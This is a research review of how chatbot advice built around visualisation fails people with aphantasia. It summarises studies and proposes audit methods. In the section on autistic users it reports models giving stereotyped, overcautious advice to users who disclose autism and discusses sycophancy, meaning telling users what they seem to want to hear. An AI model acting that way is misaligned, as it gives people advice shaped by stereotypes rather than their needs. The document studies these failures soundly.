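The clearest evidence that an imagery instruction can backfire comes from research on eyewitnesses. Police interviewers in Britain and elsewhere often ask a witness to close their eyes and mentally return to the scene before describing what happened. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* (Dando, Nahouli and colleagues, 2023) tested this instruction on 60 people with aphantasia (VVIQ scores of 32 or less) and 60 with typical imagery.

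Everyone watched a one-minute film in which two people walk into a shop and later run out, chased by a shouting man. An interviewer questioned each viewer by video call 48 hours later. A third of each group first had to picture the scene step by step, with a five-second pause after each instruction. Another third drew whatever reminded them of the event, and the rest got no help. The researchers counted how many of 71 details each person recalled correctly.

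| Help before the interview | Aphantasia: correct details | Typical imagery: correct details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.85 | 35.10 |
| Picturing the scene | 22.85 | 37.55 |
| Drawing | 34.65 | 41.00 |

Without help, the two groups did not differ reliably. In the first part of the interview, where witnesses told the story in their own words, the groups recalled almost the same number of details (19.95 and 20.05). But people with aphantasia who had to picture the scene recalled 28% fewer details in total than those who got no help.

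Dando and colleagues suggest that trying to visualise may have used up effort that these witnesses would otherwise have put into remembering in their own way. The instruction may also have discouraged them. The witnesses came from online aphantasia groups, so they already knew they could not do what the interviewer asked. Someone who has never heard of aphantasia might react differently, for instance by taking "picture the scene" as a request to think about it.

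The people with aphantasia gave less complete accounts on average, but not less accurate ones. They made 3.9 errors each, compared with 3.5 in the other group, and both groups invented about one detail per person. The differences in errors and invented details were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to detect modest ones. These results suggest that one person in *Behind a dark curtain* was too hard on themselves in thinking they would be a very unreliable witness because they "don't see things to recall".

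People with aphantasia recalled 30% less correct information in the first part of the interview, which is the figure in the abstract, but 21% less over the whole interview. Both figures average over the three kinds of help, including the one that impaired their recall, so they exaggerate how much less people with aphantasia remember without help.

The experiment had only 20 people in each condition, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It is still stronger evidence than the therapy survey, because it was randomised and counted details instead of asking people how they felt about the method. People could also easily ask a chatbot for similar help, such as with remembering an accident for an insurance claim.

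### Studying

Teachers and study guides often recommend picturing the material. If learning depended on this, students with aphantasia should struggle, or at least study very differently from others. For *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*, Cavazos, Baskin and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 450 American college students and interviewed 14 who had aphantasia.

Educational psychologists distinguish between studying to understand, studying to get good grades and memorising by rote. Students with different levels of imagery did not differ significantly in how much they did each. Those with hyperphantasia rated their memory for events as better, and were more likely to test themselves and explain the material to themselves.

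The students with aphantasia whom the researchers interviewed had their own methods: making lists, putting things into words, connecting new facts to familiar ones and combining several ways of taking in visual material. Cavazos and colleagues conclude that these methods let them do as well academically as their peers. Digard and colleagues mention another study in which chemistry learners with and without aphantasia performed similarly.

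This is reassuring about people with aphantasia who get to college, but people whom school served badly are less likely to get there. Some of the older people who wrote to Digard and colleagues remembered school as a struggle. One had trouble copying from the board as a child, and things improved only when their college provided a note-taker for their dyslexia. We can't tell from this account how much of the difficulty came from aphantasia.

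The research also doesn't show whether a particular study tip fails. A student with aphantasia who is told to picture a diagram may lose a few minutes and go back to making lists. There is also evidence that some people with aphantasia benefit as much as others from being told to use imagery as a memory aid. The case that imagery advice fails people is therefore considerably weaker for study tips than for therapy or testimony.

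### Finding out that one's mind is unusual

Advice that assumes people can form mental images can also affect how people see themselves. *Behind a dark curtain* draws on comments and emails from 52 adults with aphantasia, 48 of whom had the lowest possible VVIQ score. Most had believed that "picturing" something was a figure of speech. One had thought for over 40 years that "visualise" meant "think about".

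Their reactions to learning otherwise varied widely. One said that it had never hindered them "in the least". Another described a successful life but felt "cheated out of" a passionate one, and would "forever grieve". People were often most upset to discover that others could picture the faces of those they loved, especially relatives who had died. A few were intensely distressed. Yet people were generally glad to learn that their experience had a name and that others shared it.

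All 52 had first written to the researchers unprompted, so people with strong feelings about aphantasia are probably over-represented. The accounts show that both grief and relief occur, but not how common they are.

Relief often came from no longer having to explain a failure. Some respondents had families who thought they weren't trying hard enough to see anything. Mawtus received many emails from people who had believed they were "broken" because standard therapies hadn't helped them. A chatbot that offers a visualisation exercise as something anybody can do may encourage the same belief. A user who replies that they see nothing may also first learn about aphantasia from the chatbot's explanation. Some would welcome this, but it could be hard on someone who had come to talk about a parent's death.

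Poor memory can make well-meant advice painful in a similar way. About half of the 52 said their autobiographical memory was poor. One, who lives with anxiety and depression, can recall their children's births only by looking at photographs or videos. Advice to think back to a happy moment would remind this person of what they lack, but a suggestion to look through photographs might help.

None of these studies tested advice that relies on inner speech, such as repeating a calming phrase silently. People with little inner speech may find such advice unhelpful, or may say the phrase aloud instead.

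### How much does it matter?

One could reply that this is a minor problem. Aphantasia usually has subtle effects on everyday life, and many people with it feel no worse off. About 96% of people have more than faint imagery, so advice that uses it suits most users. Someone who gets nothing from picturing a beach can ask a chatbot for another exercise and have it in seconds, while getting one from a therapist may take weeks.

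This reply seems right for a passing request, such as a tip for falling asleep. It is less convincing for therapy, where a person may spend months on a method before giving up, and for testimony, where a witness may have only one good chance to give an account.

The reply also wrongly assumes that what helps the majority must come at the minority's expense. In the eyewitness experiment, drawing the scene produced the most details on average, both for people with typical imagery and for people with aphantasia. When asked to picture the scene, people with typical imagery gave only 2.45 more details than with no help, a gain that was not statistically reliable, while people with aphantasia gave nine fewer. If 4% of witnesses have aphantasia, the average witness would gain about two details from picturing the scene and nearly six from drawing it. An interviewer who knew nothing about a witness's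 imagery would therefore have done better to ask for a drawing.

That is a single experiment, and for some purposes imagery may be the best method for most people. In that case, a model would have to choose between giving the usual advice, offering an alternative alongside it, and asking the user first. Asking has drawbacks too. One autistic Reddit user had to rewrite a popular prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a life coach and ask detailed questions, because being questioned made their mind go blank.

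Imagery advice is most likely to fail people who have no mental imagery in any of the senses, need help with something serious, and don't know that their minds are unusual.

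## What changes when users say their minds work differently?

Users who know they have aphantasia can tell the chatbot. Mentioning a diagnosis, a trait or a way of thinking ought to solve much of the problem, since models can define aphantasia and take account of information in a prompt. But a label also brings in whatever else the model associates with it, so users who disclose may get advice based on a stereotype instead of advice meant for the typical person.

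Nobody appears to have published a test of how advice changes when users disclose aphantasia. The best evidence is about autism, and it is considerably stronger than the evidence on users who disclose nothing, much of which consists of complaints.

### Advice to users who say they are autistic

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) started from 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive, unemotional or unusually creative. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma in which it might affect the advice. For introversion, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the user can decline and rest or go and bond with the team. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype.

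The same six models answered every scenario under four conditions. The prompt described the user as autistic, as having the stereotypical trait (such as "introverted" or "shy"), as having the opposite trait, or not at all. The model had to choose one of the two options and give a reason. With ten answers per scenario in each condition, the audit produced about 345,000 answers.

The two trait conditions make the results easier to interpret. If a model more often advises introverts than extroverts to stay at home, its answers in that scenario depend on how sociable the user seems. A similar shift after "I am autistic" suggests that the model treats autistic users as introverts. Most earlier audits of this kind compared only the groups, so researchers had to infer which stereotype explained a difference.

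The advice changed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype when users stated a trait, and in 36 when they said they were autistic. Disclosure had the largest effect in the invitation scenarios. The table gives the share of answers that advised the user to decline, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | No description | Autistic | Introverted | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
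| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 76.8% | 54.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6% | 84.1% | 50.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.2% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 27.8% |

Together, the six models advised declining about 35% of the time when they knew nothing about the user and 74% when the user was autistic. Five of the six also advised declining more often for autistic users than for users who called themselves introverted, shy or antisocial, traits that an autism diagnosis supposedly implies.

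Wohn and colleagues measure the size of a change by dividing the difference between two rates by the larger rate:

gap = |P₁ − P₂| / max(P₁, P₂).

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap is (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3, or 0.79. The other models had gaps between 0.41 and 0.53 on the invitation scenarios. Across all 12 stereotypes, the average gap was 0.17, ranging from 0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the measure is relative, a fall from 10% to 5% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%. The researchers therefore also report φ, which measures how closely two yes-or-no variables are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For invitations, φ was between 0.28 and 0.59.

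The obsessiveness scenarios produced a similar result. In the original dilemma, friends are choosing a film, and the user can suggest a favourite they have seen ten times or try something new. The models favoured the familiar choice in 42% of answers when users didn't describe themselves, 69% when users called themselves obsessive or inflexible, and 82% when users were autistic (φ between 0.37 and 0.55 for the effect of autism).

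Disclosure had smaller effects on advice about dating and confrontation. The share of answers that encouraged the user to go on a date or otherwise pursue romance fell from 66% to 54%, and the share that encouraged confronting someone fell from 64% to 57%. In these scenarios φ never rose above 0.21. Advice that depended on the user's intelligence, honesty or meanness hardly changed.

### Stereotype or caution?

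The confrontation scenarios were meant to test whether models treat autistic people as dangerous, and Wohn and colleagues count this among the four stereotypes they found in most models. The raw counts don't support this well. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves violent or threatening than to users who called themselves calm, but they became less likely to recommend it when users said they were autistic. These two models were treating autistic users as people who should avoid trouble rather than as dangerous. The gap measure doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of a change.

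The researchers also checked whether each stereotypical trait had large effects in the same scenarios as disclosing autism. Obsessiveness often did (r = 0.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash), but the average correlation across all the stereotypes ranged from 0.01 for Qwen3 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3. Particular stereotypes therefore explain only part of the effect of disclosure. A general preference for the safer option fits the results better, since the large effects were all towards staying in, sticking with the familiar and avoiding arguments.

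Models' responses may also reflect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model is given only a user's identity and not their opinion, it must first use a stereotype to guess what someone with that identity would think. A model given "I am autistic" and "I'm feeling drained" could similarly guess that the user is hoping for permission to stay at home, and for many users that guess would be right.

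The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary conversations. Each prompt introduced autism as an "attribute" of the user before describing the situation, which makes it look important. The model also could not suggest a compromise such as going for one drink and leaving early. The experiment did not test an irrelevant disclosure, such as being left-handed, so some of the change could come from mentioning any attribute. That seems unlikely to explain a rise from 15.5% to 74.3%, but it could explain some of the smaller effects.

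The models are also old. The companies released all six between mid-2024 and spring 2025 and have since replaced them, some of them several times. Two were small, cheap versions even then. The audit is good evidence that disclosure can have this effect, but it can't show how large the effect is in the chatbots people use in late 2026.

### Affirming or infantilising

Whether the cautious advice is bad depends partly on who gets it. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Participants first saw charts of how disclosure had changed the models' choices, each with a reason a model had given. They then compared freely written answers to the same question with and without a disclosure.

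Participants disagreed, and some liked the advice in one situation but found it patronising in another. One appreciated the caution because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the same caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and worried about the harm such advice could do, while another thought it made sense in that scenario. Several called the tone infantilising or clinical. The paper's title comes from a participant who thought one cold answer treated the user as an emotionless alien.

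Many interviewees liked the more concrete, step-by-step style of the answers to autistic users, though a few found even this condescending. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the interviews can't show how often models write this way.

One participant assumed from a chart that the model's reasoning was condescending, but viewed it more favorably after reading that the model was concerned about the user's comfort. The explanation offers limited reassurance, because the prompt had the model give its reason after its decision. A model can give a considerate explanation for a choice it would make for almost any autistic user, and someone who sees only one answer has no chart to reveal that pattern.

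Only one of the 11 said they would not disclose their autism when asking for advice. Even the harshest critics saw some value in disclosing it, which suggests they considered the advice given without disclosure no better. Several would rather describe the relevant traits than state a diagnosis, and one recommended asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure.

It would also be odd for a model to ignore the disclosure. People mention autism because they expect it to matter, and an autistic user who finds noisy bars exhausting may well want to hear that they can stay at home. But the models gave the cautious answer about three-quarters of the time when users mentioned autism, without any information about whether those users found noisy bars exhausting.

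### A profile can change the format and leave the advice alone

Newer models adapt to a disclosure in some ways but not others. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) presents NDBench, a test that covers masking, or hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as typical. Masking can worsen autistic people's mental health, so a chatbot that recommends it may do harm even when the user asks for it.

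GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 24 questions. Some were about planning, technical subjects or distress, and others asked outright how to seem more normal. The models answered each question under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus explicit instructions. The four profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism combined with ADHD. Two models, three conditions, four profiles and 24 questions make 576 answers. Two other language model runs then scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

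| Average masking score | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference to how much the models encouraged masking, even though it went well beyond a label and listed the user's traits and how they liked information presented. The models did act on those preferences, and their answers looked better suited to the user and sounded more confident. On average, answers had about one and a half more headings with a profile, and words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to less than half of one.

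The explicit instructions told the models not to advise users to mask or "act neurotypical", and the scores fell by 44% and 36%. In one question, someone whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical tips. With the instructions, both rejected that aim and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Some users would prefer the second answer, but someone afraid of losing their job might want the tips. Gupta and Buryi did not ask any neurodivergent people to rate the answers.

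Another weakness is that the judges scored six kinds of harm or quality but agreed well enough on only two, masking and how well the answer acknowledged the user's feelings. They disagreed badly about infantilising language, one of the main complaints in the interviews by Wohn and colleagues, so the test can't show whether the profile or the instructions reduced it.

The paper gives inconsistent figures even for the two reliable measures. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the text reports agreement of 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for acknowledging feelings, while the table reports 0.808 and 0.700. All four figures pass the researchers' threshold of 0.67. The masking scores with instructions also differ, from 0.31 and 0.50 in one part of the paper to 0.29 and 0.40 in another. Both sets show that the instructions reduced masking advice, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

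### How models portray autistic people

A model's advice reveals only indirectly what it associates with a diagnosis. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play four college students working on a group assignment. One of the four was autistic, and the others knew it. The researchers ran 120 simulations, with each character autistic in 30 of them, and questioned the characters after every conversation.

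When asked whether they had had difficulties, the non-autistic characters said yes after 43% of conversations with each other and 58% of conversations with the autistic character. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the question did not mention autism. Other questions did mention autism. The autistic characters blamed difficulties on the other person not being autistic 76% of the time, while the non-autistic characters blamed autism 35% of the time. The non-autistic characters said they had treated the autistic character differently in 77% of cases.

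Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent. In its descriptions, the other characters had to be patient, check on the autistic student's progress and break down complex ideas, and the autistic student was grateful. The model wrote this way even when the character's profile called her "curious, determined, independent". In one run, it wrote that a table covered in papers and coffee cups might overwhelm the autistic student, but it never suggested this about anyone else.

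Some of this follows from the study's design. Asking a model whether a character had trouble because of someone's autism prompts it to look for trouble, and the profiles contained little else that could cause any. The study also used a single small model from 2024. But its results fit those of *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), which compared how far people and models accept myths about autism. The models were good at rejecting medical myths, but people did better on 18 items. The models did worst on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives, the areas in which users tend to ask for advice.

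The study by Rizvi and colleagues is weaker evidence of a stereotype. They had small models rewrite Reddit sentences as an autistic or a non-autistic person, and were left with 13,274 pairs after discarding unusable answers. The autistic versions preserved the original meaning as well as the non-autistic ones did, but kept slightly less of the wording, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one model, Dolphin Mistral, wrote autistic and non-autistic versions that clearly differed in content. It produced polite social encounters for the non-autistic writer and grievances for the autistic one, and its versions often had little to do with the original sentence.

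A comparison in the same study is more relevant to disclosure. A Reddit user wrote that their mother had made them laugh with a story about her continued denial of their autism. Two autistic readers recognised this as a family anecdote, but one model flagged it as hostile to autistic people. Rizvi and colleagues compared only 15 sentences, chosen because people disagreed about them to varying degrees. Still, users often disclose a diagnosis through stories like this, and a model that mistakes the story for an insult has misunderstood them before it gives any advice.

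### Names and needs

Some disabled users tell a chatbot how to respond instead of naming their disability. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 American adults, most of whom were blind, deaf or physically disabled. Asked whether they had told a chatbot about their disability, half first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells it to leave out asterisks, which a screen reader would read aloud. Another participant mentions an anxiety disorder and asks the chatbot to be constructive when requesting feedback on their writing, but sees no reason to mention the disorder when formatting a bibliography.

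Others named their condition because they expected the chatbot to work out the consequences. A participant with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, cannot stand. They named the condition when asking about a medicine, but the chatbot warned them not to stand up too quickly. Describing one's needs didn't always work either. One participant had mentioned their wheelchair and eye tracker in the chatbot's saved instructions and still got suggestions they could not use.

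Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can make the opposite mistake. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever the chatbot suggests drinking water in the evening, it adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, and the participant has given up correcting it. Most of the 12 liked not having to repeat themselves, but they wanted the information to come up only when it was relevant.

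These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often, and none of the participants asked for help with mental images. But something similar could happen to a user with aphantasia. If they mention it while asking for a relaxation exercise, the chatbot might, months later, leave all description out of a short story they want help with.

### One speech, three requests

Suppose a user with aphantasia has to give a speech at their sister's wedding and asks a chatbot how to remember it without notes. The answers below are invented examples, not the output of any model.

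| What the user adds to the request | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Turn the speech into a walk through your home. Picture your sister as a child at the front door, then the couple's first meeting in the kitchen, and look at each scene as you speak. |
| "I have aphantasia." | Memory techniques based on places won't work for you, so learn the speech word for word. Keep it short and factual, since colourful stories rely on imagination. |
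| "I don't see pictures in my head, but I always know where things are, and I remember what I've said aloud." | Give each part of the speech its own spot at home. Stand there and say that part aloud, then move to the next spot. On the day, go through the spots in order. |

The first answer is the "memory palace", an old technique in which people attach things they want to remember to places along a familiar route. It assumes the user can picture the scenes. The technique might still help a user who can't, if their sense of place is good enough. But if it fails, the answer doesn't explain why.

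The second answer takes account of the disclosure but is arguably worse, because it rules out a method that the user may be able to use without pictures. Learning the words is a reasonable suggestion, since people with aphantasia tend to report verbal strategies, as McCarty and Morales note, but it may not suit this user. The label also leaves open whether the user has faint images or none, whether they can imagine sounds, and how well they remember growing up with their sister.

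The remark about colourful stories reflects the stereotype that seems most likely to be applied to people with aphantasia, that they have no imagination. The mistake is easy to make because "imagination" can mean seeing things in the mind's eye, or inventing things and thinking of what might be. Someone can lack the first ability and still have the second, as Galton's painters did. A person who cannot picture their sister at six can still tell a funny story about her.

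No study has shown that chatbots make this mistake. The nearest test is the creativity dilemma in the audit by Wohn and colleagues. In it, a user has an unusual idea for a group project and the rest of the group is sceptical. Autistic people have long had a reputation for being unimaginative, but none of the six models became significantly less likely to back the idea when the user was autistic, and three became more likely to. GPT-4o mini's rate of support, for instance, rose from 70% to 82%.

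The same scenarios show how much the stereotype could matter if a model did apply it. Gemini 2.0 Flash told users to push for their idea 60% of the time when it had no description of them, but 24% of the time when they called themselves unimaginative, boring or something similar. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share fell from 45% to about 19%, while GPT-4o mini's advice hardly changed. If either of the first two models took "I have aphantasia" to mean "I am unimaginative", it would discourage many users from ideas it would otherwise have supported.

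A chatbot could also describe aphantasia too favourably. In *What does ChatGPT know about Aphantasia?*, Geerdink asked for the main advantages of aphantasia. ChatGPT listed better concentration, improved memory for facts, greater creativity and stronger verbal skills, and added that everyone is different. Geerdink felt that all these advantages applied to him, but the list is general enough that many people with vivid imagery would recognise themselves in it too. The positive answer isn't surprising, because the question asked for advantages. This is one undated reply, but it counts against the idea that chatbots always associate aphantasia with a lack of imagination. It is also a stereotype, and a user who believes that aphantasia has improved their memory for facts may rehearse them less than they need to.

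The third answer is the best of the three because the user stated what the model had to guess in the other two. It would be just as good if the model's training data had never mentioned aphantasia. The profiles in NDBench suggest that models are fairly good at following such stated preferences, even when their underlying advice stays the same. In this case, the user mainly needs the right choice of method.

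But the user had to know a good deal about their own mind to write that sentence. Someone who found out about aphantasia last week may know only the term, and someone who still thinks "picture your sister" is a figure of speech doesn't know even the term.

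## How could the bias be tested?

The evidence doesn't show how often chatbots' advice depends on mental images or what changes when a user mentions aphantasia. Researchers could measure both with methods they already use for other traits. They would need to audit chatbots' advice, test what models say about other people's minds, compare simulated questionnaire scores with real ones, and test the effect of disclosing aphantasia. The sample prompts and thresholds in these proposals are only illustrations.

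### An audit of advice

In the audit, researchers would send models ordinary requests from users who say nothing about their inner experience. They would then count the answers that suit only people who can form mental images, talk to themselves silently or relive their past.

The requests would cover relaxation, memorising, grief, planning and reading fiction. Grief and planning are included because Dawes and colleagues found that people with aphantasia report less vivid memories and imagined futures. Fiction is a less obvious choice. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* points out that people with aphantasia don't report trouble understanding language but react less strongly to frightening stories, so advice to picture the characters may matter more for enjoying a novel than for following it.

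The audit could use twelve requests on each of the five topics and collect ten answers to each request, all in fresh conversations, for a total of 600 answers per model. The requests should avoid words like "picture" and "imagine", which would invite the advice that the audit is meant to detect. The same requests should go to people who give this kind of advice, such as therapists and teachers. A friend might also suggest picturing a beach, so only a matched comparison can show whether models make this assumption more than people do.

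Judges would score each answer as follows:

1. Find the main suggestion, which is the one the answer recommends most strongly or, if it has no favourite, the first.
2. Decide whether someone without mental images could follow it as written. Do the same for inner speech and for relived memory.
3. For each of the three, give 0 if they could follow it, 1 if they couldn't but the answer offers an alternative they could follow, and 2 if it offers none.
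4. Copy out the words that decided the score.

If raters copy out the words that led to each score, others can check the scores. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a mental health conversation benchmark in which clinically trained reviewers highlight the text behind each score. One of the 20 behaviours they score is whether the model makes assumptions about the user.

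| Sample request | Invented main suggestion | Imagery | Inner speech | Relived memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I keep lying awake worrying about work. What can I do to calm down? | Close your eyes and watch the colours change as the sun sets over a quiet beach. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday is my dad's first birthday since he died. How could I mark it? | Take yourself back to a happy day with him and live it again, or cook his favourite meal. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
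| I have to learn a ten-minute talk by Friday. What's the best way? | Repeat each part silently in your head until it sticks. | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The main result is the share of answers that score 2, reported separately for imagery, inner speech and relived memory. Adding the three scores together would hide which users the advice leaves out.

Metaphors make the scoring harder. A program that counted visual words would greatly overcount references to mental images, because it would include phrases like "I see why you're worried". "Picture how the week will go" probably just means "think about it", which a person without imagery can do, but "watch the colours change" depends on how the imagined scene looks. "Picture a beach" is ambiguous, since many people with aphantasia take it as a figure of speech. Judges should mark such cases as unclear, and researchers should report the result both with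 and without counting them as needing imagery.

A score of 2 indicates what an answer presumes but doesn't establish that the advice would fail. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people with aphantasia to follow either the model's usual answer or an alternative, and measure how well each worked.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 60% of a model's answers need imagery and offer no alternative, compared with 40% of the answers from people. The number of independent answers needed from each side is roughly

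n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 answers. Rarer advice requires more answers, such as about 432 to tell 10% from 5%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that does this kind of calculation.

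Ten answers to the same request are not independent, because a model that suggests the beach once will probably suggest it again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction. The required number of answers is multiplied by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per request and ρ is how similar answers to the same request are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3 and m is 10, the multiplier is 3.7, and 95 answers become 352, which takes 36 requests.

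Collecting more answers to a few requests doesn't solve the problem. With ρ at 0.3, even an unlimited number of answers to ten requests would be equivalent to only about 33 independent ones (10/0.3). The 60 requests proposed for the audit would give the equivalent of about 162 independent answers, which is enough. The 12 requests on a single topic would give the equivalent of only about 32, so the audit could reliably detect only a very large gap within one topic, such as 67% against 33%.

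These figures are somewhat cautious because models and people answer the same requests, and comparing them request by request removes some of the variation. The analysis should still treat each request as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for answers grouped by request, and *evalci* can resample whole requests instead of single answers. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum for such methods as about 50 groups, which is another reason to write 60 requests.

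The same problem affects claims about language models in general, because each model then counts as one group. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. An audit of six chatbots can provide much stronger evidence about those six than about other chatbots.

Five topics and three kinds of inner experience allow 15 comparisons for each model. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 54% (1 − 0.95^15). Researchers should correct for this, as Chandrahas did when reanalysing a published ranking of nine models. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

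### What do models say about other people's minds?

In the attribution test, researchers would tell the model what a person did and ask what that person experienced. A prompt might read: "Ana looked at two drawings and correctly said they showed the same object from different angles. What was going on in her mind?"

The behaviour used in the test should reveal little about the person's imagery. Comparing shapes is suitable because people with aphantasia are about as accurate at it as others. McCarty and Morales' puzzles would also work, since people with higher scores on the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ) did no better at them.

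Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, offer a way to score the answers. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and had them do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Another model then sorted every claim about the user into one of four categories: grounded in the facts, a reasonable step beyond them, a stereotype, or a fabrication. Stereotypes and fabrications made up 35% to 49% of the claims, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, the figure was 27% for choosing a gift and 59% for describing the user's apartment. Claims about a user's inner experience may be more like those about the apartment, because a model can infer almost nothing about it from a few facts about someone's job and hobbies.

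Judges using these categories might well accept "Ana turned the object round in her mind's eye" as a reasonable step, since most people have mental images. They should therefore also record whether the model presents this as fact, as likely, or as impossible to determine from the description, because only the first treats the majority's experience as everyone's.

Researchers can also ask for numbers and compare them with known prevalence. In a new conversation, the model would give the probability that Ana can form mental images that are more than faint. If her behaviour says nothing about her imagery, the best answer is about 95.8%, because 4.2% of people in the pooled data from Wright and colleagues scored 32 or less. For a stated probability p, the penalty could be

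0.958 ln(0.958/p) + 0.042 ln(0.042/(1 − p)),

which is zero for the best answer. A model that said 99.9% would get a penalty of 0.117, and one that said 90% would get 0.023. The rule therefore punishes near-certainty about five times as heavily as slightly too much doubt. Changing Ana to Andrew should make no difference, since imagery has no clear link to gender.

This number describes an ability, and no survey of the general population shows whether Ana actually had an image while comparing the drawings. For ordinary moments, such as waiting for a bus, experience sampling provides a rough standard. The review *Inner Speech* gives estimates that inner speech occurs in about 20% to 75% of moments, depending on the method, and a fair test would accept any answer in that range. The range is wide, but a model that described everyone as constantly talking to themselves would still fall outside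 it.

Questionnaires can't narrow this range. In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, 51 people first described their inner speech in general and then reported on it when a phone app prompted them. The two sets of reports agreed fairly well on how abbreviated the inner speech was (r = 0.69), but not at all on how much of it was self-evaluation (r = 0.03).

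Asking each model whether it had assumed anything would give misleading answers, although it would be easier. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as stereotypes or fabrications, while Sun and colleagues' independent judge classed 49% of them that way. Models that classed fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims (a rank correlation of −0.60), though with only 12 models this could be due to chance.

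### Comparing whole distributions

In the distribution test, a model would fill in the 16-question VVIQ as 1,000 invented people, with no mention of imagery in the prompt. Researchers would then compare its scores with human scores. Two of the three datasets that Wright and colleagues pooled were already openly available and cover 6,014 people. Using the same 16 questions avoids the conversion needed to interpret Ranjan and Odegaard's results.

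The prompt should not describe imagery, even in neutral terms. In the same experiment, reported in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) described "typical imagery" to the models by saying that most people can form "moderately vivid" pictures. This is close to the wording of the scale's middle option, so the prompt may explain why the models rated typical imagery slightly too low. Total scores were also 5.4% higher when models could see their earlier answers. People can remember their earlier answers, so the test should keep the models' answers in the conversation.

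A test should compare the spread of answers as well as the average. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had ten models imitate Korean shoppers who had said how many packets of instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. Several models came fairly close to the average quantities. But a baseline that ignored the promotions and used the same pooled human answers for each one matched the spread of real answers more than twice as well as the best model did.

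They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose human VVIQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 57 and a standard deviation of 12. A model that gave everyone 57 would be about 9.6 points away from the human distribution. If the model's scores had the same average but a standard deviation of 7.5, roughly what Ranjan and Odegaard's figures imply for their models, the distance would be about 3.6 points. Researchers can judge whether such a distance is large by comparing it with the distance between different human samples.

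This measure is not very sensitive to small groups. If the 4.2% of people with faint or absent imagery score 25 on average, raising all their scores to 57 would remove every person with aphantasia but change the distance by at most about 1.3 points (0.042 × 32). The test should also report the share of scores at or below 32, which should be about 42 in 1,000, and the share at or above 75, which should be about 61 in 1,000.

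Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same data. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in security surveys. The models looked closer to the experts on a measure of overall shape than on one based on chi-squared, because they chose rare options too often. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the opposite problem in simulated exam candidates, whose answers vary too little. The proposed test has to be able to detect both an excess of rare answers and a lack of variation.

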